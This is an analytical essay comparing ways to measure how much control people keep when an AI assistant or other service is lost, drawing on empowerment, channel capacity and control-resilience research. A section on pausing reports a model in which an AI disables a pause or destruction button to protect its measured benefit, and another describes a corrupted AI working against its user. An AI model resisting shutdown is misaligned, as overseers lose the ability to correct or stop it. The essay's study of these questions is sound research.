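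The same paper tested an agent whose world model did include a coming loss. Deadly lava spread from one corner of the world. At first it cut off only a few places, and the agent hardly reacted. Its estimates for different actions ranged from about 55 to 65 reachable places, close enough that random sampling could change their order. That range is 0.24 bits, four times what B adds on average. The agent reacted only as the lava cut off more of its sampled routes, and in some runs it then built a dam or dug tunnels. A late reaction was therefore sometimes enough, but a person can't always set up a fallback after notice of withdrawal arrives.

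### Prices

Empowerment is the same whether A costs $20 or $80, as long as the person can use it. Klyubin and colleagues write that actions with the same effect need not be distinguished unless other criteria, such as costs, matter. The model accounts for price only if its state includes the person's money.

Suppose the person has $100, pays p dollars of it for A, and can spend any whole number of the remaining dollars on other things. An outcome is now a combination of what gets done and how much the person spends elsewhere. With A, the person can spend from 0 to 100 − p dollars elsewhere, which is 101 − p possible amounts, so they can reach 1,024 × (101 − p) combinations. Doing without A adds p more, in which nothing gets done but the person spends more than 100 − p dollars elsewhere. If B is free, doing without A adds 8p instead, because all eight of B's outcomes are possible with each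 of those larger amounts.

| Price of A | A alone | A and free B |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 16.34 bits | 16.34 bits |
| $80 | 14.40 bits | 14.43 bits |
| $99 | 11.07 bits | 11.47 bits |
| $120 | 6.66 bits | 9.66 bits |

B is no longer a pure duplicate, because paying the rent through B leaves more money than paying it through A. B still adds almost nothing while A is cheap. When A costs $120, it is unaffordable, and B adds the same 3 bits as it does after a withdrawal. A usage limit would work the same way if the model included the remaining allowance.

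The totals mean little, because counting in cents instead of dollars would add roughly six bits to every row without changing anything for the person. The measure also counts a one-dollar difference in spending as a distinct outcome, just like the difference between paying the rent and not paying it.

### Withdrawal as somebody's decision

Calculating channel capacity requires a fixed probability for each result of each action. Past records give at least a rough probability for outages. But a withdrawal is a decision, so its probability depends on what the provider or government wants and how others respond. In January 2026, a defence contractor had no record it could use to calculate the chance that the Pentagon would exclude Claude.

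If q is the probability that A is missing, B adds 3q bits of empowerment. That is 0.03 bits when q is 1% and 1.5 bits when q is 50%, so if A might be withdrawn, the result depends largely on the modeller's guess at q.

Having B could also change q. Suppose a provider is less willing to cut off customers who can easily leave, so that q is 2% for a person without a fallback and 1% for a person with one. Average empowerment is then 9.80 bits without B and 9.93 with it, a gain of 0.13 bits, which is more than twice the 0.06 calculated with q fixed. Having B could instead raise q if a regulator is more willing to ban a service because its users have alternatives.

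A model with a second decision-maker would be more realistic, but *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the formula for one agent doesn't extend directly to several who affect each other. Earlier work that Salge and colleagues summarise found situations in which one agent could gain empowerment only at another's expense, and others in which both gained. A provider and its customer could be in either position. The one-agent formula gives 10 bits both to a customer with a guaranteed contract and to one whom the provider could cut off tomorrow, unless the model includes that threat. Worst-case measures don't require an estimate of the probability of a cutoff, and risk-averse measures give rare losses more weight.

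### How assistance methods estimate empowerment

Du and colleagues trained assistants whose reward included the human's empowerment. In one test, a simulated person on a grid tried to reach a goal, and the assistant could move heavy blocks out of the way but didn't know the goal. It estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 action sequences and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct final positions of the person and the blocks. When blocks surrounded the person at the centre of the grid, this assistant always freed the person. An assistant that tried to guess the goal from a long list of possibilities succeeded half the time.

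The second test used *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. Counting positions is impractical in continuous space, so the assistant simulated ten random flights and used the variance of their end points instead. Twenty people landed successfully 33% of the time with this assistant and 17% with one that had no empowerment bonus.

Adding a duplicate action can even reduce variance. Suppose an agent chooses at random between two actions, one leading to position 0 and the other to position 10. The variance of its position is 25. Adding a second action that leads to position 10 makes that position twice as likely as the other, and the variance falls to about 22, while true empowerment stays at 1 bit.

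Neither test removed the assistant partway through. Du and colleagues had simulated pilots fly without an assistant only for comparison. One pilot, which pressed the wrong control 30% of the time, landed 12% of the time alone and 31% with the assistant. The human players practised alone before playing with the assistants, but the study did not include another solo round afterwards, which would have shown whether they had come to depend on the help.

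*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) introduces a method for more complex settings that estimates "effective empowerment", the mutual information between the human's current action and a later state, given how the human and the assistant actually behave. Neural networks learn to predict how much more likely a future state becomes once the human's action is known, and the assistant's reward is based on this difference. A discount factor γ gives less weight to later steps.

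This version has no maximum over possible actions, so it measures the control a person exercises rather than the control they could have. An unused fallback therefore adds nothing, even if it would have worked perfectly. In one comparison the standard γ was 0.9, which puts most of the weight on roughly the next ten steps. If each step were a day, an event a year away would count for almost nothing.

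Myers and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, higher effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the human's average reward. One assumption is that the human can eventually reach any state. A permanent withdrawal violates this assumption because no action leads back to the states in which A works. The experiments used *Overcooked*, a cooking game in which an assistant passes ingredients to a simulated cook, and a larger version of the block grid. The assistant stayed for the whole task in both.

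In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) extended this work to language models. They trained coding assistants to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. A second language model finds those points by estimating how likely each stretch of existing code is. In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a baseline 78% of the time. But the training data are finished programs, which contain no information about a provider's outages or prices.

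*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song et al., 2025) averages empowerment over the states an agent meets while it works, so a state it never meets doesn't count. If A fails at random on 2% of days, a 30-day record has a 55% chance of containing no failures. An estimate from such a record would give B no value. Even an estimate from years of data would give B no value as protection against a withdrawal of A that had not happened yet.

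## Measures that account for losing a channel

Channel B adds only 0.06 bits to a person's average empowerment, because A works on nearly every day. The simplest worst-case measure recalculates the person's empowerment after removing each channel in turn and keeps the lowest result instead of an average.

### Removing one channel at a time

Power-grid planners use a similar standard, the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep supplying its customers after losing any one component, such as a line or a generator. The person with only channel A has 0 bits left after losing it. The person with both channels has 10 bits left after losing B and 3 after losing A, so the lowest result is 3 bits.

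This calculation is useful for withdrawals because it requires no probabilities. It requires a list of things that can fail, and the result depends heavily on what is on that list.

| Channels | Lowest result if only whole channels can fail | Lowest result if shared parts can fail too |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| A and B, nothing shared | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| A and B behind one login | 3 bits | 0 bits |
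| A and an equally good app on A's model | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| A and an equally good assistant, nothing shared | 10 bits | 10 bits |

The app on A's model looks like a much better fallback than B until the list includes the model.

The calculation also assumes that any remaining channel will work. B is counted as providing 3 bits even if it broke a year ago and nobody has tested it since. The calculation also ignores how often A fails and how long each failure lasts.

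*Minimal Actuator Selection for Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Ballotta and Joseph, 2026) turns this idea into a rule for choosing actuators, the parts that act on a system, such as motors or valves. The rule is to find the smallest set of actuators that can still steer the system to any state after any f of them fail. Each independent part of the system's behaviour then needs f more actuators than it would if none could fail.

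Let f be the number of channels a person must be able to lose and still pay the rent, file taxes and fix software. Channel A does all three, so with f = 0 the smallest sufficient set is A alone. With f = 1, each task needs a second channel, and the person might add B for the rent, a neighbour for the taxes and a repair shop for the software. If there is no repair shop, no set of channels meets the standard. Setting f = 2 would also cover a shared cause that stops any two channels at once.

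Some measures average over the possible losses instead of taking the worst. *On quantification of systemic redundancy in reliable systems* (Befekadu and Antsaklis, 2015) compares a system's long-run behaviour with and without each of its controllers and averages the differences. The method applies only to systems that stay stable after any single failure, so it would exclude a person who has only A.

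Averaging over losses also has a weakness when applied to empowerment. With apps A and B, losing A leaves 3 bits and losing B leaves 10, so the average is 6.5. Adding a third app that does nothing new raises the average to 7.7 bits, although losing A still leaves only 3.

### When the sender doesn't know the state

Engineers who design wireless links have a related problem, because the sender often doesn't know how good the connection is. In *A General Formula for Compound Channel Capacity*, Loyka and Charalambous (2016) study the compound channel, which stays in one of a known set of states for the whole transmission. The states have no assigned probabilities. The receiver knows which state the channel is in, but the sender has to use one code that works in all of them.

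In the example, the two states are "A works" and "A is missing". With A alone, no code works when A is missing, so the compound capacity is 0 bits. Adding B raises it to 3 bits, because the person could use B every day to send any of its eight tasks. This equals the removal-based result, but the plan leaves A idle. Someone who can see whether A works gets 10 bits on days when it does and 3 bits on days when it is missing. Loyka and Charalambous distinguish compound capacity from worst-case capacity, which a sender can achieve only by knowing the state.

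Effros, Goldsmith and Liang (2008), in *Capacity Definitions for General Channels with Receiver Side Information*, consider channels whose states have probabilities. Ordinary capacity for these channels depends on the worst state, however unlikely. They call this pessimistic and formalise an alternative, capacity versus outage. The designer accepts that the receiver will lose all data for some share q of the time, and the capacity is the highest rate at which it can decode the data the rest of the time.

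| Measure | Needs probabilities? | Does the person know whether A works? | A alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest result after a removal | No | Yes | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Compound capacity | No | No | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Capacity versus outage, q below 2% | Yes | No | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Capacity versus outage, q of 2% or more | Yes | No | 10 bits | 10 bits |

B's value therefore drops from 3 bits to zero once the person tolerates outages on 2% of days. *Source-Channel Coding and Separation for Generalized Communication Systems* (2009) describes the receiver as turning itself off during an outage, so partial service doesn't count. Expected capacity, a third definition, counts whatever gets through in each state, weighted by the state's probability. But the sender still doesn't know the state, so B adds less than 0.002 bits.

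Effros and colleagues argue that averages make sense when there is both a short and a long horizon. A wireless customer wants each message to arrive within a couple of minutes but pays by the month, so a few lost messages matter little if the monthly total is good. The same reasoning applies to short outages of A, but not to a lasting withdrawal.

Compound capacity can also overstate a user's control when the message is an action. Suppose an assistant either always obeys or always does the opposite, and its user doesn't know which. The compound capacity is 1 bit, because an observer who did know could work out every order from its result. But the user has no useful control, because they can't choose the result.

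### A measure based on goals

Heitzig and Potham propose measuring people's power by the goals they could reach. They designed the measure as an objective for an AI system that doesn't know what people want, so it covers a wide range of possible goals. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which the rent is paid.

The first step calculates C(g) for each goal g. C(g) is the probability that the person reaches the goal, reduced by a discount factor for each time step of delay. This probability comes from a model of how the person would behave, including mistakes.

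The second step combines the goals into one person's power:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ.

The exponent ζ expresses a preference for reliability. It must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With ζ = 2, a person who can bring about either of two outcomes with certainty has log₂(1² + 1²), or 1 bit. If a coin toss decides the outcome whatever the person does, the result is log₂(0.5² + 0.5²), or −1 bit.

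This step can account for lack of practice. Suppose A is missing and one of B's eight outcomes is to leave things as they are. If the person is so out of practice that they achieve each of the other seven only 80% of the time they try, I is log₂(7 × 0.8² + 1), or 2.45 bits instead of 3.

The third step combines people:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over everyone and ξ is the aversion to inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 10 bits each score 9. If one has 19 bits and the other 1, the total number of bits is the same but the score is only about 1.

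The last step combines different times and possible futures:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ].

Here Pₜ is the power at time t, γ is the AI's discount factor and E is the average over possible futures. η measures aversion to power that varies over time, and ρ aversion to uncertainty.

Heitzig and Potham derive most of these formulas from axioms, for example that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise P. The axioms for the last step also allow risk-neutral and risk-seeking versions, but Heitzig and Potham chose the risk-averse one because they want the AI to reduce uncertainty.

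### A 2% chance of losing A

For one person and one day, with ξ, η and ρ all at 1, the long-term score reduces to −log₂ E[2^(−I)]. If A is missing on 2% of days and B always works, the scores are

A alone: −log₂(0.98 × 2⁻¹⁰ + 0.02 × 2⁰) = 5.58 bits

A and B: −log₂(0.98 × 2⁻¹⁰ + 0.02 × 2⁻³) = 8.18 bits.

B adds 2.6 bits to this measure, more than 40 times what it adds to average empowerment. The average behind it uses 2^(−I) for each possible day, which is 1/1,024 for a day with A and 1 for a day with no channel. With A alone, the 2% of days without A therefore make up 95% of the total, and adding B divides their contribution by eight.

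The reliability preference has almost no effect here. Suppose the AI calculates I once, before anyone knows whether A will work, and ignores the discount for delay. Without B, the person reaches each of the 1,023 goals that require action with probability 0.98. B raises seven of those probabilities to 1. The sum of squares rises from 983.5 to 983.8, and I rises by only 0.0004 bits. Each goal looks fairly safe on its own. Only the last step evaluates each possible day as a whole, and so accounts for all 1,023 goals failing together.

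The result depends strongly on the aversion parameters, and in this simple case only their product matters. The table divides each score by that product to make the figures comparable.

| Product of ξ, η and ρ | A alone | A and B | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 9.80 bits | 9.86 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 0.1 | 9.71 bits | 9.82 bits | 0.11 bits |
| 1 | 5.58 bits | 8.18 bits | 2.60 bits |
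| 2 | 2.82 bits | 5.82 bits | 3.00 bits |
| Unlimited | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |

The top row matches average empowerment and the bottom row matches the removal-based minimum. The AI's designer has to choose a point between them.

### An AI that plans for its own failure

These scores assume that the AI's model of the world includes the loss of A. If A is the AI making the plans, it has to model its own failure. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a fixed chance at each step that the AI stops working, temporarily or permanently, and does nothing. They expect this to prevent plans that make people too dependent on the AI.

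They also suggest allowing for a chance that the AI becomes permanently corrupted and starts to minimise people's power. If A holds the password to B, a defunct A might still leave the person with 3 bits of power, but a corrupted A could leave them with 0. An AI that accounts for this risk therefore has a reason to keep B out of its own reach.

Heitzig and Potham report no test of either addition. Their paper is theoretical, and they leave experiments to a companion paper.

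How much the AI values a fallback depends on the failure rate it assumes. In the table, the AI can either help the person keep B or double the number of outcomes that A offers, and all three aversion parameters are 1.

| Assumed chance that A is missing | A alone | A and B | A with 2,048 outcomes, no B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 bits | 10.00 bits | 11.00 bits |
| 0.01% | 9.86 bits | 9.98 bits | 10.73 bits |
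| 0.1% | 8.98 bits | 9.83 bits | 9.39 bits |
| 2% | 5.58 bits | 8.18 bits | 5.61 bits |
| 10% | 3.31 bits | 6.22 bits | 3.32 bits |

The two options are equally good at a rate of about 0.056%, or one day in 1,800. Below that, the AI would do better to expand what it can do itself. An AI that maximised average empowerment would choose expansion even at a rate of 2%, because doubling A's outcomes adds 0.98 bits to the average.

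The appendix requires the rate per step to be greater than 1 − γ. If a step is one day and γ is 0.99, the AI must assume a chance of failure above 1% a day. A withdrawal rate of 2% a year is only about 0.005% a day, so using it would require a γ of about 0.99995 or higher. A designer who wants a realistic rate therefore needs an AI that gives almost as much weight to next year as to today. The designer may also work for the provider, which has little commercial reason to choose a high rate.

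An earlier version of the measure, in Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), built some of the caution into the model of the person by assuming that people plan for the worst action the AI has not ruled out. This gives the AI a reason to make binding commitments, since each one reduces what people have to guard against. A guaranteed notice period before a withdrawal would have a similar effect.

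### Pausing the AI

The measure also affects whether an AI would let people pause it. Suppose the person has y bits of power with the AI's help and x bits without it. A working pause button adds one bit, because the person can choose whether the AI is active. But pausing costs y − x bits for as long as it lasts. If the AI expects the person to pause it with probability p at each step, Heitzig and Potham find that it will leave the button enabled roughly when

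pγ(y − x) < 1.

With A alone, y is 10 and x is 0. If γ is 0.99, the AI accepts the button when p is below about 10%. With B, x is 3 and the limit rises to about 14%. A better fallback makes pausing more acceptable because the person loses less. These figures are only illustrative, since the approximation is for large x and y.

The proof also has an inconsistency that changes the numbers. It uses y^(−ξη) where the definition of the score requires 2^(−ξηy). With the score as defined and the parameters at 1, the same derivation gives

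pγ(2^(y−x) − 1) < 1.

The limit on p is then about 0.1% without B and 0.8% with it. The AI would tolerate far less pausing in both cases, but B makes a bigger difference, raising the limit eightfold.

For most parameter values, the AI would also disable a button that destroyed it, because that loss would be permanent. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether this is undesirable, since the AI would do it only when doing so increased people's power under the paper's measure. A provider trying to retire a faulty model would probably consider it undesirable. Fallbacks would help here too, because an AI with this objective has less reason to resist shutdown if people can manage without it.

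### When a lost channel works against the user

Some failures are worse than an assistant that stops working and does nothing. After the Nauka module docked with the International Space Station, a software failure fired its thrusters, and the station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. Other thrusters had to counteract Nauka's until it ran out of fuel.

*Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2022) uses this case to introduce a stricter test. A target is resiliently reachable if the remaining actuators can steer the system to it no matter what the lost ones do. The controller can't command the lost actuators, but it can respond to them because sensors measure what they are doing.

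Suppose A can move some quantity by up to 10 units an hour in either direction, and B by up to 3.

| Situation | Guaranteed speed towards the target | Time needed, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both obey | 13 units an hour | 1 |
| A stops | 3 units an hour | 4.3 times as long |
| A works against the user | None | Never arrives |
| B works against the user | 7 units an hour | 1.9 times as long |

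*Quantitative Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems* (Bouvier, Xu and Ornik, 2021) defines quantitative resilience as the time normally needed to reach a target divided by the time needed after the loss of control, for the target where this ratio is lowest. Unlike a number of bits, this measure accounts for delay. It is 7/13, or 0.54, when B works against the user, and 0 when A does.

A weaker fallback can partly replace a dominant channel that is lost, but it can't overcome one that works against it. Bouvier and Ornik found the same pattern in a model of a fighter jet. Swivelling the engine thrust affects the jet's pitch and yaw more than all its other actuators combined, so they can't counteract a fault there. The jet can still counteract a fault in any one of the other eight actuators.

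A hostile actuator can do more harm when it controls more of the system. In a simulated three-room office, a worker who took over one room's door and window could make the rooms take 2.6 times as long to reach the right temperature, while someone who took over the central heating and cooling could make them take 4.7 times as long.

The most useful protection for someone with an AI assistant is a way to cut it off. If the person can revoke A's access to the bank account, a hostile A becomes an absent one and B can take over. But the person has to notice the problem first, and an assistant that quietly sends money to the wrong account might go undetected for weeks. In the control-theory models, by contrast, the controller sees every harmful action as it happens.

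### Failures at the worst moment

A failure can also do more harm at some times than at others. *Measuring the Redundancy of Information from a Source Failure Perspective* (Milzman, 2024) describes a building with two entrances and a camera at each. One guest will arrive tonight, and is equally likely to be invited or uninvited and equally likely to use either door. Together, the cameras always show whether the guest is invited, which is 1 bit of information. Each camera alone records the guest half the time, so it provides half a bit on average.

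Under two established measures, half a bit of this information is redundant. Milzman defines redundant information as the amount that remains under the worst pattern of failures in which at least one source always works. Here that amount is zero, because the camera that fails could always be the one the guest walks past, leaving only a view of an empty doorway.

Removing one camera permanently would still leave half a bit, so a removal-based measure would not detect the problem. The same can happen with control channels. Suppose one assistant can pay bills and another can book medical appointments. If the first fails only when a bill is due and the second only when the person is ill, one is always working but neither helps. This could happen if a service becomes overloaded just when many people need it.

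Milzman's measure allows any number of sources and failures, and the failures can be correlated. It covers only sources that visibly stop, so it would not apply to a camera that showed a false picture.

### What each measure captures

| Measure | Outage | Withdrawal | Price | Shared causes | Hostile use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average empowerment | Yes, with little weight | Needs an assumed rate | If the model includes money | If the model includes them | No |
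| Lowest result after a removal | Yes, but not its length or frequency | Yes, without a rate | Only as a complete loss | If the list includes shared parts | No |
| Compound capacity | As a possible state | Yes, without a rate | Only as a complete loss | If joint failure is a possible state | No |
| Capacity versus outage | If it is more common than the person tolerates | Needs an assumed rate | Only as a complete loss | Through the probability of joint failure | No |
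| Heitzig and Potham's score | Yes | Needs an assumed rate | If the model includes money | If the model includes them | With an assumed rate of corruption |
| Resilient reachability | Yes | Yes, without a rate | No | If several actuators fail together | Yes |
| Quantitative resilience | Yes, including delay | Yes, without a rate | No | If several actuators fail together | Yes |
| Milzman's redundancy | If the source visibly stops | If another source remains | No | Unless every source fails | Only harmful timing |

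None of these measures handles a price rise well, because a dearer assistant can still do everything it did before.

### Do worst-case measures overpay for safety?

A person who maximised the removal-based minimum could give up far too much for safety. Instead of the full A alone, they would choose B together with a version of A limited to the same eight outcomes, because that arrangement keeps 3 bits after any single loss and the full A alone keeps none. In the units used earlier, they would lose 70 on the 98% of days when A works and gain 29 on the other 2%, an average daily loss of about 69 for a gain of 0.6. Loyka and Charalambous similarly describe compound capacity as over-pessimistic when a very bad state is also very unlikely.

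The list of possible failures also has no natural end. Any set of fallbacks would fail under some combination of events, so a planner who included every combination would give everyone a score of 0.

Heitzig and Potham's score takes probability into account but can still be extreme. With the aversion parameters at 1 and a 2% chance of losing A, a version of A with only 54 of its 1,024 outcomes, combined with B, scores higher than the full A without B. Whether that is too cautious depends on how much the other 970 outcomes are worth, which a count of outcomes doesn't measure.

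The best reply is to treat the worst case as a minimum requirement instead of something to maximise. Under the N-1 rule, for example, planners decide which losses the grid has to survive and then look for an affordable design that meets that standard. Similarly, a person could require that the eight essential tasks survive the loss of any one provider, and otherwise use the best assistant available. They would give up only what it takes to keep B, which was one unit a day in the earlier example. Heitzig and Potham mention a similar use for their score, in which an AI pursues some other aim but may not reduce people's long-term power. Such an AI could not talk its user into giving up B if its model included the possibility of its own failure.

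The person still has to decide which losses to include, but that is easier than estimating how likely each one is. They should clearly include the loss of a single provider, because providers and governments have already ended people's access to AI services. Few people need to plan for losing every AI service, the power supply and the banks on the same day. The objection is right about tasks that can wait, for which the average is a better guide than the worst case.
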